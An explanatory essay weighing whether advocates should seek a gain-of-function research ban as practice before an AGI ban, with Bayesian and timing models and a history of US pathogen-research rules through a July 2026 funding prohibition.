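# Should easier policy problems come first? Gain-of-function research, AI governance and alignment

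## The 2022 proposal to ban gain-of-function research first

Gain-of-function research is laboratory work that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Scientists have argued since 2011 over whether anyone should do the kind that makes pathogens more harmful or more transmissible. In April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the earliest writers to warn that advanced AI could kill everyone, told people who hoped to outlaw dangerous AI that they should win a ban on gain-of-function research first. His advice is an example of an easy-first strategy, which takes on a more tractable problem before the most important one. The alternative, hard-first, starts with the most important problem.

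The exchange took place on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI write. On 1 April Yudkowsky had posted an essay there that gave humanity almost no chance of solving alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their makers or users intend. He recommended that people aim to "die with dignity" instead. (The date was less of a joke than it looked. A comment that Yudkowsky endorsed confined the joke to the title and the last answer.)

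One commenter argued that if alignment is going to fail, the solution is to stop anyone from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The commenter gave policy better than even odds of working if people tried it seriously, because big companies have a lot to lose from breaking the law, there are few of them to inspect, and US export controls already cover some software. An agreement with China seemed impossible for now, but the commenter thought a widely accepted argument about the danger could change that.

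Another commenter pointed to the US government's pause on funding for gain-of-function work. The coronavirus researcher Ralph Baric feared at first that the pause would end his research. Then, on this commenter's account, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, decided that his work was not officially gain-of-function and kept funding it. The commenter called regulating that field "easy mode" compared with AI. The optimist granted that AI policy was hard, but replied that if alignment looked impossible even with thirty years and huge sums of money, a very hard policy looked easy by comparison.

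Yudkowsky answered by proposing to pursue the ban on gain-of-function research first. He argued that winning the "relatively easy case" would bring valuable experience, and that failing would "allow foolish optimists to have their dangerous optimism broken over shorter time horizons." *The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)*, a post from the same month that criticises MIRI's strategy, quotes the proposal as an example of his reasoning.

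### What each ban would have to forbid

Gain-of-function research became notorious because of experiments on H5N1, a bird flu. H5N1 seldom infects people and does not spread easily among them, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. That year, Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin each produced an altered virus that had gained the ability to spread through the air between mammals. They showed this in ferrets, which virologists use because flu behaves in them much as it does in people.

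A US advisory board on biosecurity first wanted the journals to hold back details. *What kinds of biosafety risks are associated with biotechnology research?* reports that the US health department then asked the board to meet again, and that in March 2012 the board recommended full publication. Dutch export controls, which cover intellectual material as well as goods, held up Fouchier's paper until he obtained a licence. Kawaoka's paper then appeared in *Nature* and Fouchier's in *Science*. One claimed benefit of such work is that it could help predict when an animal virus is about to jump to people and start a pandemic. The obvious worry is that an accident or theft could also start one.

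Taken literally, "gain-of-function research" includes work that nobody wants to ban, such as engineering bacteria to make insulin. Biologists informally use the term more narrowly, and governments have written definitions that match neither usage. This is partly why officials and critics could argue for years about whether US-funded coronavirus work in Wuhan was gain-of-function research. Definitions of the related term "dual-use research of concern" also differ between organisations, as shown by those collected in the discussion of *advice on communicating in and around the biosecurity policy*. Still, a rule can name specific organisms and outcomes, such as greater transmissibility. The US government took roughly this approach when it barred federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in July 2026.

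A law against AGI would have nothing similarly concrete to regulate. A sceptic in the 2022 thread asked for a ban detailed enough to be a statute, then tried to draft one.

- Developers could submit their code to an approval office before running it. The office would need staff who can tell AGI code from other code, and the whole technology industry would fight it.
- Lawyers could enforce a list of forbidden acts, much as financial regulators do. That mostly catches people who work in public. The US road-safety regulator knew to write to George Hotz about his self-driving kit because Hotz had posted videos of it.
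- The law could forbid the harm itself. But murder and overthrowing the government are already crimes, and the case that worries people is a developer who runs a program expecting it to be fine.

The sceptic preferred a limit on computing power, under which nobody could use more than a set amount without going to the government. This avoids having to define intelligence, but it works only if AGI needs more computation than the limit allows and regulators can deal with people who pool thousands of home computers and governments that build secret machines. Another commenter suggested freezing the capability of chips at the factories, which are few and hard to hide.

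The two bans also differ in how complete they need to be. A pathogen ban that stopped nine in ten of the riskiest experiments would remove a large share of the risk. But Yudkowsky's essay assumed that if two leading AI companies held back, a third would destroy the world perhaps a year later. On that view, an AI ban with one serious gap would do little more than delay the disaster. In line with that view, MIRI's 2024 communications strategy aimed to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

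MIRI, Yudkowsky's own institute, made policy one of its objectives in 2023, within about a year of his comment. No general ban on gain-of-function research existed anywhere at that point, so the institute was taking on the harder problem first. This doesn't refute the comment, because the release of ChatGPT had since made officials more willing to discuss extinction, but it does suggest that he meant it more as a challenge to optimists than as a plan.

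### Experience and evidence

Yudkowsky's sentence contains two arguments. The experience argument is that winning an easier case teaches skills that help with the harder one. The evidence argument is that the result of an easier case shows whether anyone can win the harder one. He associated experience with victory and evidence with defeat, though either outcome can provide both. *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans* argues that defeat can also provide experience. Campaigners might learn what works, or they might be blocked repeatedly and learn what doesn't.

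The experience argument depends on carry-over, the degree to which success on the easier problem raises the chance or speed of success on the harder one. A commenter under *The case for Doing Something Else* thought carry-over would be high because a global ban on gain-of-function research would face many of the same blockers as a global halt to AGI and require solving many of the same sub-problems. The commenter conceded that the ban is not a strictly necessary step. Advocates could win the AGI halt without it, and then the time and people the ban took would need another justification.

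The evidence argument is about inference, and a little arithmetic shows what it can deliver. Take an optimist who thinks there is a 50% chance that a ban on AGI is politically winnable. Suppose that in a world where it is winnable, a serious campaign against gain-of-function research succeeds 90% of the time, and that in a world where it isn't, the easier campaign still succeeds 60% of the time. (These figures are invented.) By Bayes' rule, a success should raise the optimist's 50% to

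0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 60%,

while a failure should lower it to

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 20%.

Success on an easy policy problem is weak evidence that people would succeed on a hard one, because those who would fail at the hard problem often succeed at the easy one too. Failure is more informative, which fits Yudkowsky's expectation that the exercise would mostly rid people of their optimism.

A failure is strong evidence only if two conditions hold, the first being that somebody actually tried. If nobody campaigns, a ban will almost certainly fail whether or not it was winnable, so the optimist should stay at about 50%. One reader understood MIRI to have reasoned that a halt to AI was practically impossible because the world could not even ban gain-of-function research. Another commenter in the same discussion asked how much effort the AI safety community had ever put into such a ban. Even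 if banning AGI were half as hard as solving alignment, and banning gain-of-function research a tenth as hard as that, the commenter doubted that the community would have succeeded by 2022, given how little it had done. This seems right given the arithmetic above, since the lack of a ban in 2022 would have been strong evidence only if a determined campaign had failed.

The other condition is that the easy case must be easier in the ways that decide the outcome. Governments do not work through problems in order of difficulty. Another discussion on the forum gave nuclear weapons as a counterexample, because limiting their spread, so far as states have managed it, was probably harder than a gain-of-function ban would be. If so, governments can succeed at a harder problem even if they fail at an easier one.

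The two arguments also differ in practice, depending on who does the work. If biosecurity specialists win a ban on their own, everyone can observe the result, but the people who want to regulate AI gain no skill from it. *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run* suggests that this was a real possibility. It reports the impression that the people thinking about such a ban did not see it as a rehearsal for AI, and that leading biosecurity people may have thought there were easier ways to make progress in their own field. Conversely, a campaign that wins because a pandemic has just frightened legislatures would train its staff well but provide little evidence about the prospects for AI regulation in ordinary times. Getting the evidence only requires watching the campaign, whereas getting the experience requires sending people who would then not be working on AI.

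### What "easier" means

Both arguments depend on the assumption that a gain-of-function ban is the easier case. But a policy problem can be easier in several ways, and the ban is not easier in every way.

| What makes a ban easier | Disputed pathogen research | AGI research in 2022 | Easier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer actors | Few laboratories do it; many more could | Perhaps under 20 Western firms if a project costs over $1 billion; far more if it is cheap | Unclear |
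| Less profit at stake | Mostly grants and publications | Large commercial returns well before AGI | Pathogens |
| Weaker opposition | A committed profession | Rich companies and governments that want an advantage | Pathogens |
| Clearer definition | Disputed, but a rule can name organisms and outcomes | No agreed test; computing power as a stand-in | Pathogens |
| Lower cost of a failed attempt | Little damage to later AI policy | A hostile industry and perhaps a partisan split | Pathogens |
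| No entrenched overseer | The NIH, with decades of control | None | AI |

Profit is probably the largest difference. States have given up some weapons that were expensive to maintain and of little use to them, whereas AI is profitable for its developers at every stage. The sceptic who tried to draft the ban described a series of rewards in which AI first prevents car accidents, then keeps soldiers out of danger, then cures cancer, until at some unmarked point people lose control of the future. A regulator would have to intervene while AI was still bringing these benefits.

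Opposition to a pathogen ban is smaller, but it may still be enough to block one. One commenter in the thread considered the ban practically won, since intellectuals are easy to persuade and their opinions tend to become law within about fifty years. Others disagreed. The US government had dropped its earlier funding pause after three years. Even after a pandemic with a suspected laboratory origin, the scientists whose reputations were at stake argued their side hard in public, while most other people saw it as a minor issue. A small group that cares a great deal usually prevails when most people care only a little. Tobacco companies held off smoking bans for about half a century after the link to cancer was known, and virologists have a far more sympathetic case.

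The best practical argument for starting with the easier problem is that a failed campaign against gain-of-function research would leave AI policy roughly where it was. *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run* contrasts this with a clumsy attempt to regulate AI directly, which could turn the industry against all later rules. It could also give one party a reputation for being anti-AI, and the other party would then take the opposite position. People in biosecurity may not agree that a beginner's mistakes do less harm in their field, since they would have to live with the results.

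The last row comes from the most direct reply to Yudkowsky in the thread. It asked whether he had ever talked to people who had led successful policy efforts, and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency among the results of such efforts. It said that measures with low political salience and broad expert agreement pass all the time. According to the reply, gain-of-function research was under the NIH, an old bureaucracy that does not like listening to outsiders, while AI had no such body in 2022. It added that officials kept asking what they should do about AI, and that the experts shrugged or contradicted one another.

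This is a good objection to the evidence argument. If a pathogen ban fails because the NIH protects its field, the failure is weak evidence about a field without such an agency. But the reply works only if the experts agree, and its writer admitted that they did not agree on AI. An entrenched overseer is also useful to a government that has decided to act. Much of the disputed pathogen work depends on public grants, so a government can stop much of it by refusing to fund it, as the United States did in July 2026. The companies trying to build AGI raise their money privately, so no agency can end their work by withdrawing a grant.

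## Experience gained against time and people spent

Even if a ban on gain-of-function research would be easier to win than a ban on AGI, it would still take years of work, and some of the people doing that work could have spent those years on AI. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much they would learn and how long they would have left to apply it to AI.

Andrew Critch's *Pivotal Act Intentions* (2022) argued against the idea that the first company to build a safe AGI should use it to shut down its rivals by force. Critch thought AI companies could instead demonstrate surprising capabilities to influential outsiders, who would then help regulate the technology. In the comments, the alignment researcher John Wentworth asked why governments would respond to such a demonstration when frightening demonstrations with pathogens had not produced a ban. Yudkowsky repeated his challenge to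 optimists, telling Critch to go and get gain-of-function research banned, which he said should be "vastly simpler".

*Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run* is a comment replying to Wentworth, with a follow-up about priorities. The commenter thought the risk from biology was much lower than the risk from AGI. If so, a ban could be worth more as a rehearsal for AI than ordinary biosecurity work, and specialists who weren't thinking about AI would have no reason to rank the ban that highly. The commenter stressed that this was very uncertain, because smart people disagreed about whether such a ban was achievable or useful as practice, and wanted people from the two fields to work through the question together.

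The comment doesn't specify which skills would transfer. Plausible candidates are drafting a definition that researchers can't evade, finding out which officials make the decisions, and keeping a coalition together when a government offers only part of what it asked for.

### Small wins

*Small Wins* (Weick, 1984) makes a more general argument for starting with something manageable. Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist, thought that people often describe social problems as so large that they can't think about them well. He relied on the Yerkes-Dodson law, according to which arousal improves performance up to a point and then harms it, with that point coming sooner on difficult tasks. People under strain fall back on the responses they learned first and overlook signs that a situation is new. So telling people that a problem is grave helps them if they already know what to do, but otherwise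 makes them perform worse. Many advocates of an AI ban believe that everyone may die, but they disagree about what should be in the law, which is close to the worst case on Weick's account.

His remedy was the small win, "a concrete, complete, implemented outcome of moderate importance". His best political example is William Ruckelshaus, who became the first head of the US Environmental Protection Agency in the early 1970s. Ruckelshaus had a mandate to clean up the whole environment and set most of it aside. Air pollution was the more visible problem, but he had found an obscure 80-year-old law that let him act against cities for water pollution, so he announced five major lawsuits on the agency's first day. The quick progress gave the agency a reputation, and a long series of successes followed.

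Weick thought that wins like this attract allies and resources and make the next solvable problem easier to see. He also compared them to "miniature experiments" that reveal where resistance lies. People gain experience of their opponents by provoking them over something small. Feminists who campaigned against sexist wording in English, for example, found their opponents more scattered and less formidable than they had expected.

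But a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research is too big to be a small win in Weick's sense. It looks more like his example of a large win, the Equal Rights Amendment to the US constitution, which needed many parties to act together and which a few defections could defeat. A small win would be something like persuading one funder to require an outside review of risky experiments. Weick also warned that the next solvable problem is seldom the next logical step, and that nobody can plan a series of small wins towards a major change, as in Yudkowsky's sequence of pathogens first and AGI second, because each win alters the conditions for the next.

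One of Weick's examples counts against carry-over. By February 1980 the Pittsburgh Steelers, an American football team, had won 59 of 60 games under their coach Chuck Noll against teams with losing records. Against teams with winning records they had won 29 and lost 26, a success rate of 53%. Weick concluded that great teams reliably win the easy games. That may be good advice for a football team, which gets credit for every game. But a campaigner who cares mainly about one very hard problem should note that the Steelers won nearly all their easy games and still lost almost half of the hard ones.

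His industrial evidence has a similar limit. Over three decades, most of the savings from new techniques at DuPont's rayon plants came from minor technical changes made by people who knew the existing process well. Those people learned by doing, but applied what they learned to the same process.

Weick and Yudkowsky also disagree about how people should respond to failure. Weick wanted people to treat a small failure as a local setback, because they tend to generalise from one disappointment and give up, whereas Yudkowsky wanted the optimists to generalise. The sensible response depends on how similar the failed case is to the harder one, but a movement that trains its members on easy cases probably needs most of them to follow Weick's advice.

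### How early reforms build or lose support

Economists studied the order of reforms more formally after the fall of communism, when governments in Eastern Europe had to decide what to change first. In *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, Dewatripont and Roland (1995) modelled a government that can introduce reforms all at once or in stages, when nobody knows in advance how well the reforms will work overall or who will gain from them. They found that a staged package may be easier to start, and that the best order creates constituencies for the later reforms. In an earlier version, they also argued that stages may make reforms harder to reverse, because people respond to the early ones by investing.

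A successful reform can help the next one in two ways. The public uses the result of one reform to predict the result of another, and people who gained from the early steps have a reason to defend the programme.

A pathogen ban would create few committed supporters. Its main benefit, a lower chance of a pandemic, is spread thinly over everyone, and hardly anybody would owe a business or a career to it except the staff of the body that enforces it. An inspectorate with trained people, a budget and some interest in a wider remit might be more useful to later AI regulation than the ban itself. The public might also learn that a government can forbid a line of research without crippling medicine, though the research in this case makes little money.

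Early success can also make a programme lose support. Willems (2012) explained how in a chapter of *Essays on optimal experimentation* written with the economist Sweder van Wijnbergen. Suppose everyone knows that a reform will benefit 68% of people and harm the other 32%, each by the same amount, but nobody knows who the losers will be. If the government reforms one industry after another and everybody in the early industries gains, the people still waiting can work out that all of the losers must be among them.

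Once 40% of the population has gained, the remaining 60% consists of 28 percentage points of future winners and 32 of future losers. Someone who is still waiting now has a 47% chance of gaining. The people waiting are a majority, so they can vote to stop a reform that has so far harmed nobody. (With these figures, opinion among them turns once the winners pass 36% of the population.)

Willems and van Wijnbergen offered this as an explanation for cases such as Slovakia in 2006. Its economy was growing by 6.3% a year and unemployment had fallen from around 20% to 10.6% in four years, yet voters removed the reforming government. China's early reforms, by contrast, seem to have increased support for further reform. China opened special economic zones in 1980 and reformed region by region. A region has its own winners and losers, so people elsewhere could probably learn more about their own prospects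 from a region's success than from the success of one industry.

The comparison with technology bans is loose, since AI companies don't have to guess whether an AI ban would hurt them. But Willems and van Wijnbergen also found that the effect is stronger when voters believe the government chose the order strategically. Advocates who openly call a pathogen ban practice for an AI ban would reveal their strategy to AI companies. Those companies could start lobbying years before anyone drafted the AI ban, and they have far more money for it than virologists do.

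### The case against the detour

The simplest objection is that a campaign against gain-of-function research would take time and people. Those who most want an AI ban tend to think that little time is left and that few people are working on a ban. The campaign would also need help from biosecurity specialists, who may have other priorities.

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on both AI risk and pandemics, listed developments that would substantially reduce the risk from viruses. They included broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, immunity against a new pathogen in fewer than 100 days, cheap tests and sequencing, and better containment in laboratories. A critic on LessWrong complained that the list included nothing to reduce gain-of-function research, and suspected that Open Philanthropy had left this out to avoid a conflict with virologists. The critic may be right, but avoiding that conflict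 may have been sensible, because vaccines and tests also help against natural outbreaks and developing them requires virologists' cooperation.

A US government employee who works on oversight of dangerous pathogen research gave newcomers a related warning. Many scientists in the field had faced years of hostile press coverage, and some had received death threats, so a newcomer who began by calling for a total ban risked not being invited back. An AI campaigner who plans to leave the field anyway would lose little from this mistake, but colleagues who stay would be harmed more.

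The skills might not transfer to AI at all. In the discussion under *Pivotal Act Intentions*, Wentworth himself said that people know what a plague looks like and why to fear it, whereas the central problems in AI are hard to notice. A campaigner who succeeded against gain-of-function research would have learned to mobilise people against a familiar danger, and against opponents with little money at stake. Some of the tactics might even backfire. One LessWrong user believed that foreign critics had persuaded China to outlaw human cloning by telling it that cloning would embarrass Chinese science, and thought the same appeal to prestige could work for gain-of-function research. In AI, prestige comes from having the strongest models, so that appeal could encourage their development.

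About a year after the discussion, Wentworth conceded that he deserved to lose a little credit for his original argument, because governments had moved slightly closer to stopping work on AI capabilities. There was still no ban, and he didn't expect one. But even this small movement counts somewhat against the experience argument, because it came before anyone had succeeded on gain-of-function policy.

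### The missed chance in 2013 and 2014

The best chance to gain policy experience with little time and few people was in 2013 and 2014, when scientists were arguing in public about gain-of-function research. A LessWrong user later asked why the community had paid so little attention to the research at the time.

One person looked into gain-of-function research around the end of 2014, just after the US government had paused funding for some of it. This person reasonably concluded that the problem was not neglected, and then failed to notice when the pause ended three years later. Another was a doctoral student at Harvard's school of public health when the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch organised an open letter about the danger. The student told several organisations close to the community about the letter and offered to introduce them to Lipsitch. The student had the impression that they considered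 the issue important but outside their core mission, because they saw it as a catastrophic risk and not an existential one (a risk to humanity's survival or long-term future).

A third person disputed the premise, recalling a good deal of writing, funding and advocacy on the subject. Open Philanthropy, for example, had spoken to Lipsitch in 2014, but the grant to him mentioned in the discussion, about $320,000, dates from 2020. A critic thought someone should have given him around a million dollars a year much earlier, though the critic admitted this might not have been enough.

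The organisations that turned the issue away reasoned that harder problems should come first, and by their own standards they may have been right about the size of the risk. But they seem to have left out the value of training. A campaign in 2014 would have given a young movement some contact with legislators and funding agencies at a time when few officials would have listened to it about AI anyway.

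Missing the end of the pause did teach one lesson that took little time or effort to learn. When a government stops something pending a review, somebody has to be watching when the review finishes. A participant suggested publishing a forecasting question as soon as such a pause begins, so that the question's resolution would alert people. AI campaigners can use this advice without having fought for a pathogen ban themselves.

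### How large the gain would have to be

A simple model shows how much experience would justify the detour. It is an illustration and not an estimate of anyone's real chances.

Suppose that a community working full-time on the hard problem has a constant chance of success per unit of time, λ. It has T years before success would come too late. If everyone works on the hard problem throughout, the chance of success is

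1 − e^(−λT).

Now suppose that a share s of the people spends the first t years on the easy case while the rest carry on. Afterwards everybody works on the hard problem, and experience has made the whole community faster by a fraction g. The chance of success becomes

1 − e^(−λ[(1 − s)t + (1 + g)(T − t)]).

Easy-first is better when the expression in square brackets is larger than T. This simplifies to

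g > s·t / (T − t).

The rate λ has dropped out, so people who disagree completely about how hard an AGI ban is can still agree on whether to practise. The decision depends on how the time lost, s·t, compares with the time left to use the experience, T − t.

Four years is a convenient value for t, since a little over four years passed between Yudkowsky's comment and the US funding prohibition of July 2026. There is no agreed figure for T. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*. The same month, in a debate published by Dwarkesh Patel, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation, which is 14 years away. The optimist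 in the original 2022 exchange had imagined having thirty years.

| Years left (T) | Basis | Gain needed if everyone moves for four years | Gain needed if a tenth of the people move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Christiano's warning | The easy case ends too late | The easy case ends too late |
| 10 | Intermediate value | 67% | 6.7% |
| 14 | Erdil's median | 40% | 4% |
| 30 | The 2022 optimist's hypothetical | 15% | 1.5% |

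Christiano was describing a serious risk, not the most likely date, and Erdil was discussing the automation of work, so neither forecast is a deadline for legislation. An AGI ban would also have to take effect before AGI arrived, so T should be somewhat shorter than either figure suggests.

A campaign about viruses seems unlikely to make everyone who works on AI policy 40% faster, but a gain of 4% seems quite possible. This appears to favour sending a small team, but only if the team brings back something that the people who stayed behind can use, such as a tested legal text or an introduction to the right officials. If only the tenth who went become faster, by a fraction h each, the community's overall gain is s·h. The condition then becomes h > t/(T − t), which does not depend on the share s. With 14 years left, each member of the team would again need to become 40% faster.

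The result also depends on how long the campaign lasts. A two-year effort by everyone would need a gain of only 17% if 14 years remained, but 200% if three remained. Four years may be too optimistic. The US prohibition came about fifteen years after the scientific dispute began in 2011, and it covers only federal funding in one country. A fifteen-year campaign for a real ban would run past Erdil's median.

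Most people are unsure about T, including Erdil, who gave about a 20% chance to AI overtaking every human expert before 2029. As a rough model, suppose T has a one-in-five chance of being two years and is otherwise 14. If success is unlikely in any one year, the gain needed to make a four-year campaign by everyone worthwhile rises from 40% to about 45%. The increase is modest because a community with only two years left would probably have failed under either strategy. So a small chance of a very early deadline doesn't settle the question in favour of starting with the harder problem, although someone who thinks three years is the most likely figure should skip the practice run.

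By the same formula, someone in 2014 who expected to have until 2040 would have needed a gain of 18% if everyone spent four years on the campaign, or under 2% if only a tenth of the community did. The required gain has risen every year since, because less time remains.

### What the model leaves out

The model has a fixed number of people, but a campaign might recruit some who would never have started with AI. Weick tells how the organiser Saul Alinsky got a demoralised neighbourhood group to picket for an infant medical service that he knew the authorities would grant if the group just asked. The easy victory energised people who had mostly given up. If a pathogen campaign brought in public-health lawyers and a few of them stayed on for AI, their work could make up for the lost time even if the original staff learned nothing. Biosecurity people who would not have worked on AI anyway can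 also join the pathogen campaign without taking any staff time from the AI campaign.

Allies and reputation could raise or lower g. A group that wins a sensible rule on pathogens becomes more credible with the officials it met. But alienating virologists may hurt its reputation with other scientists, so a clumsy campaign could make g negative. Partial success might also reduce the demand for further action.

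Fatigue is probably the most serious omission for Yudkowsky's version of the plan. After some years, most reforming governments in post-communist Europe suffered from what economists called "reform fatigue". Campaigners get tired too, and Yudkowsky expected failure to demoralize the optimists. If an AGI ban is winnable but a defeat over pathogens convinces half of its best advocates that it isn't, the practice run will have done a lot of damage.

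The constant rate λ is unrealistic too, because some years are much better than others for passing laws. Roland, in *The Role of Political Constraints in Transition Strategies*, described the main argument for a big bang as the need to use a window of opportunity while political constraints are loose. Campaigners who left AI policy in April 2022 for a four-year practice run would have missed the opening that ChatGPT created that November. They would have missed much less if they had left in 2014.

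## United States rules on gain-of-function research, 2011 to 2026

In the fifteen years after the H5N1 experiments, the US government paused its funding for some gain-of-function research, resumed it, wrote stricter rules, replaced them before they had much effect, and then adopted a prohibition. The prohibition is at least a partial win in what Yudkowsky called the "relatively easy case", although people who worry about AI had little to do with it.

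### The first rules and the 2014 pause

Flu researchers made the first concession. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that they voluntarily halted work on H5N1 during the dispute over publication and resumed it in January 2013. A month later the government released two documents with new policies for research on H5N1 and certain other pathogens and toxins.

A more general policy had existed since March 2012, when the White House told federal agencies to review the projects they funded for "dual use research of concern", meaning legitimate research that somebody could easily misuse to cause harm. The policy covered 15 dangerous agents and toxins and listed seven worrying outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or helping it evade a vaccine. In September 2014 a companion policy made universities responsible for spotting such projects too. Officials and researchers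 were supposed to agree on precautions, but neither policy banned any experiment.

The government went further after a bad summer for federal laboratories. In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention discovered that it might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and in July someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. Marc Lipsitch and other scientists published their open letter about gain-of-function research the same month. On 17 October the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air between mammals. (SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses.)

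Francis Collins, then the NIH director, later said the pause had stopped 21 projects. It allowed exceptions for work that the head of an agency judged urgently necessary for public health or national security. The NIH exempted ten of the projects, five on flu and five on MERS, which left 11 paused. Some of the exemptions made sense. For example, researchers wanted to adapt MERS to mice so that they could test vaccines and drugs in them. But the rule also let the agency that had funded the projects release nearly half of them.

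The pause was supposed to last until the government had a permanent policy, which took three years. The advisory board that had handled the H5N1 papers deliberated, a contractor produced a risk assessment of more than 1,000 pages, and the White House issued guidance in January 2017. That December the health department adopted a review procedure based on the guidance, and the NIH lifted the pause.

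Under the 2017 procedure, a health department committee had to review any project likely to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen" before the NIH could fund it. To qualify, a pathogen had to be likely both to spread widely among people and to make many of them seriously ill. The department did not publish the committee members' names, and the committee reviewed only a few projects in the years that followed.

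### Stricter rules after the pandemic

Covid made the 2017 definition look too narrow, because a rule aimed at highly lethal pathogens might miss a virus that kills a small share of the people it infects. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in *The New York Times* that the government's advisory board had proposed extending reviews to pathogens with lower fatality rates. The board also discussed software that could find ways to make a pathogen spread faster. Lipsitch thought the board's first draft made important advances but left a lot out.

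The Biden administration adopted a new policy in May 2024. *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a *Science* report carried by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, attributed the policy to the pandemic and to concern about US-funded studies in Wuhan that had manipulated bat viruses distantly related to the one that causes Covid. The final rules were narrower than those the government had proposed a year earlier.

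This policy sorted research into two categories. NIH told its grant holders that Category 1 was dual-use research involving a much longer list of agents than before, and Category 2 was work involving pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Both needed extra oversight, but neither was banned. Lipsitch told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that he gave the policy an A minus. He found it much clearer and more specific than the old guidance, but was disappointed that the government would not give the public detailed information about the risky research.

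Universities had a year to prepare for the 2024 federal oversight policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025 under the U.S. Government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024). On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed officials to revise or replace the policy. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, describe the policy as introduced and then quickly rescinded, although its formal replacement came only in July 2026.

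The order also suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. In June 2025, the NIH's *Terminating or Suspending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* (2025) explained to researchers how the agency would apply this. According to extracts that the University of Maine gave its staff, the NIH would end support for such projects if foreign entities ran them in countries of concern or in countries without adequate oversight, and would suspend all others at least until a new policy existed. It counted a project as dangerous if it made an infectious agent or toxin more transmissible or better able to cause disease.

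This definition covered a lot of research. In July 2025, the American Society for Microbiology wrote to the NIH on behalf of 40 organisations to protest against the suspension of "dozens of grants", including research that it said people had long recognised as essential to public health (ASM, 2025). That is more than the 21 projects stopped by the 2014 pause, which, unlike this suspension, was limited to flu and two coronaviruses. Even some people who wanted stricter rules were uneasy. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, while other experts called its wording vague and too broad.

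The order gave the White House 120 days to write the replacement policy. The White House took more than fourteen months, and the projects remained suspended throughout.

### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) carries the date 20 July 2026, and the administration released it on 28 July. It prohibits federal funding for DGOF research at home and abroad. Research falls under the prohibition if it could do serious harm to society and if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

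1. making a biological agent more harmful;
2. disrupting immunity to the agent, or making a vaccine against it less effective;
3. making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect;
4. making the agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
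7. creating or reconstructing an agent that is eradicated or extinct.

A footnote adds mirror organisms to the first item. These are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules found in ordinary life, and some biologists fear that immune systems would not recognise them.

The list is nearly identical to the one in the 2012 policy. Officials used the earlier list to decide which projects on 15 named agents needed closer review. The government now uses it to define what it will not fund, and applies it to any microbe or toxin that can harm people, animals, plants, supplies or the environment. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, a legal summary, describes this as a shift from a system based mainly on lists to one based on risk. Researchers therefore have to judge what an experiment might do,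 because the 2026 policy does not specify which pathogens are dangerous.

Without the condition about harm to society, the seven outcomes would cover a great deal of ordinary microbiology, since laboratories routinely change which cells a virus can infect or select bacteria that resist an antibiotic. The policy's examples of harm to society include lost trade in an important farm product and a surge of hospital admissions that impairs the health system.

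The policy separates DGOF research from "potential" DGOF research, which could result in one of the same outcomes but does not seek it or carry a substantial risk of it. Agencies may fund potential DGOF research after a review. An outcome counts as potential if relevant experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy does not define a substantial risk or give a number for either threshold, so it is unclear how far above "non-trivial" a risk must be for the work to be prohibited.

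Some cases are still easy to judge, such as a laboratory that tries to make H5N1 spread between ferrets. The laboratory is seeking greater transmissibility in a virus that could cause a pandemic, so no agency may fund the work. A harder case would be a laboratory that grows a coronavirus with antibodies to learn which mutations let the virus escape them. The researchers may want to design a better treatment, but they could end up with a virus that resists an existing one. Whether they can get federal money depends on how likely the experts think that outcome is, how much harm the mutant could do, and whether a weakened virus would serve the same purpose.

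A footnote to the definition also calls for weighing the research's contribution to drugs and vaccines against its possible harm to society. The policy separately states that it doesn't prohibit the development of essential medical products. A researcher working on a vaccine can therefore argue that the work falls outside the ban, an argument unavailable to a researcher who is only curious about transmissibility. Reviewers will decide how far this argument extends.

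### Reviews and penalties

Most of the responsibility falls on the principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. Before applying for federal money, the investigator must attest in writing whether the research is DGOF or potential DGOF. If it might be either, the investigator must work with a new university committee to prepare an initial analysis of risks and benefits. The committee needs at least five members who know enough biology to judge the work and have no conflict of interest. An official the university appoints for this purpose must also certify that the application is truthful.

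If an agency is considering the project for funding, the investigator and the committee must write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks. The plan must change the experiments so that no DGOF research takes place. The agency then sends the case to a single federal review body, which should normally answer within 90 days. The body can work faster when the research responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security.

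The review body checks that a proposal falls outside the prohibition on DGOF research and recommends changes if necessary, so researchers cannot use the review to get an exemption. The policy calls this body independent, and its members must declare that they have no conflicts of interest, but the funding agencies set it up and some of its members are officials. The agencies also make the final funding decisions.

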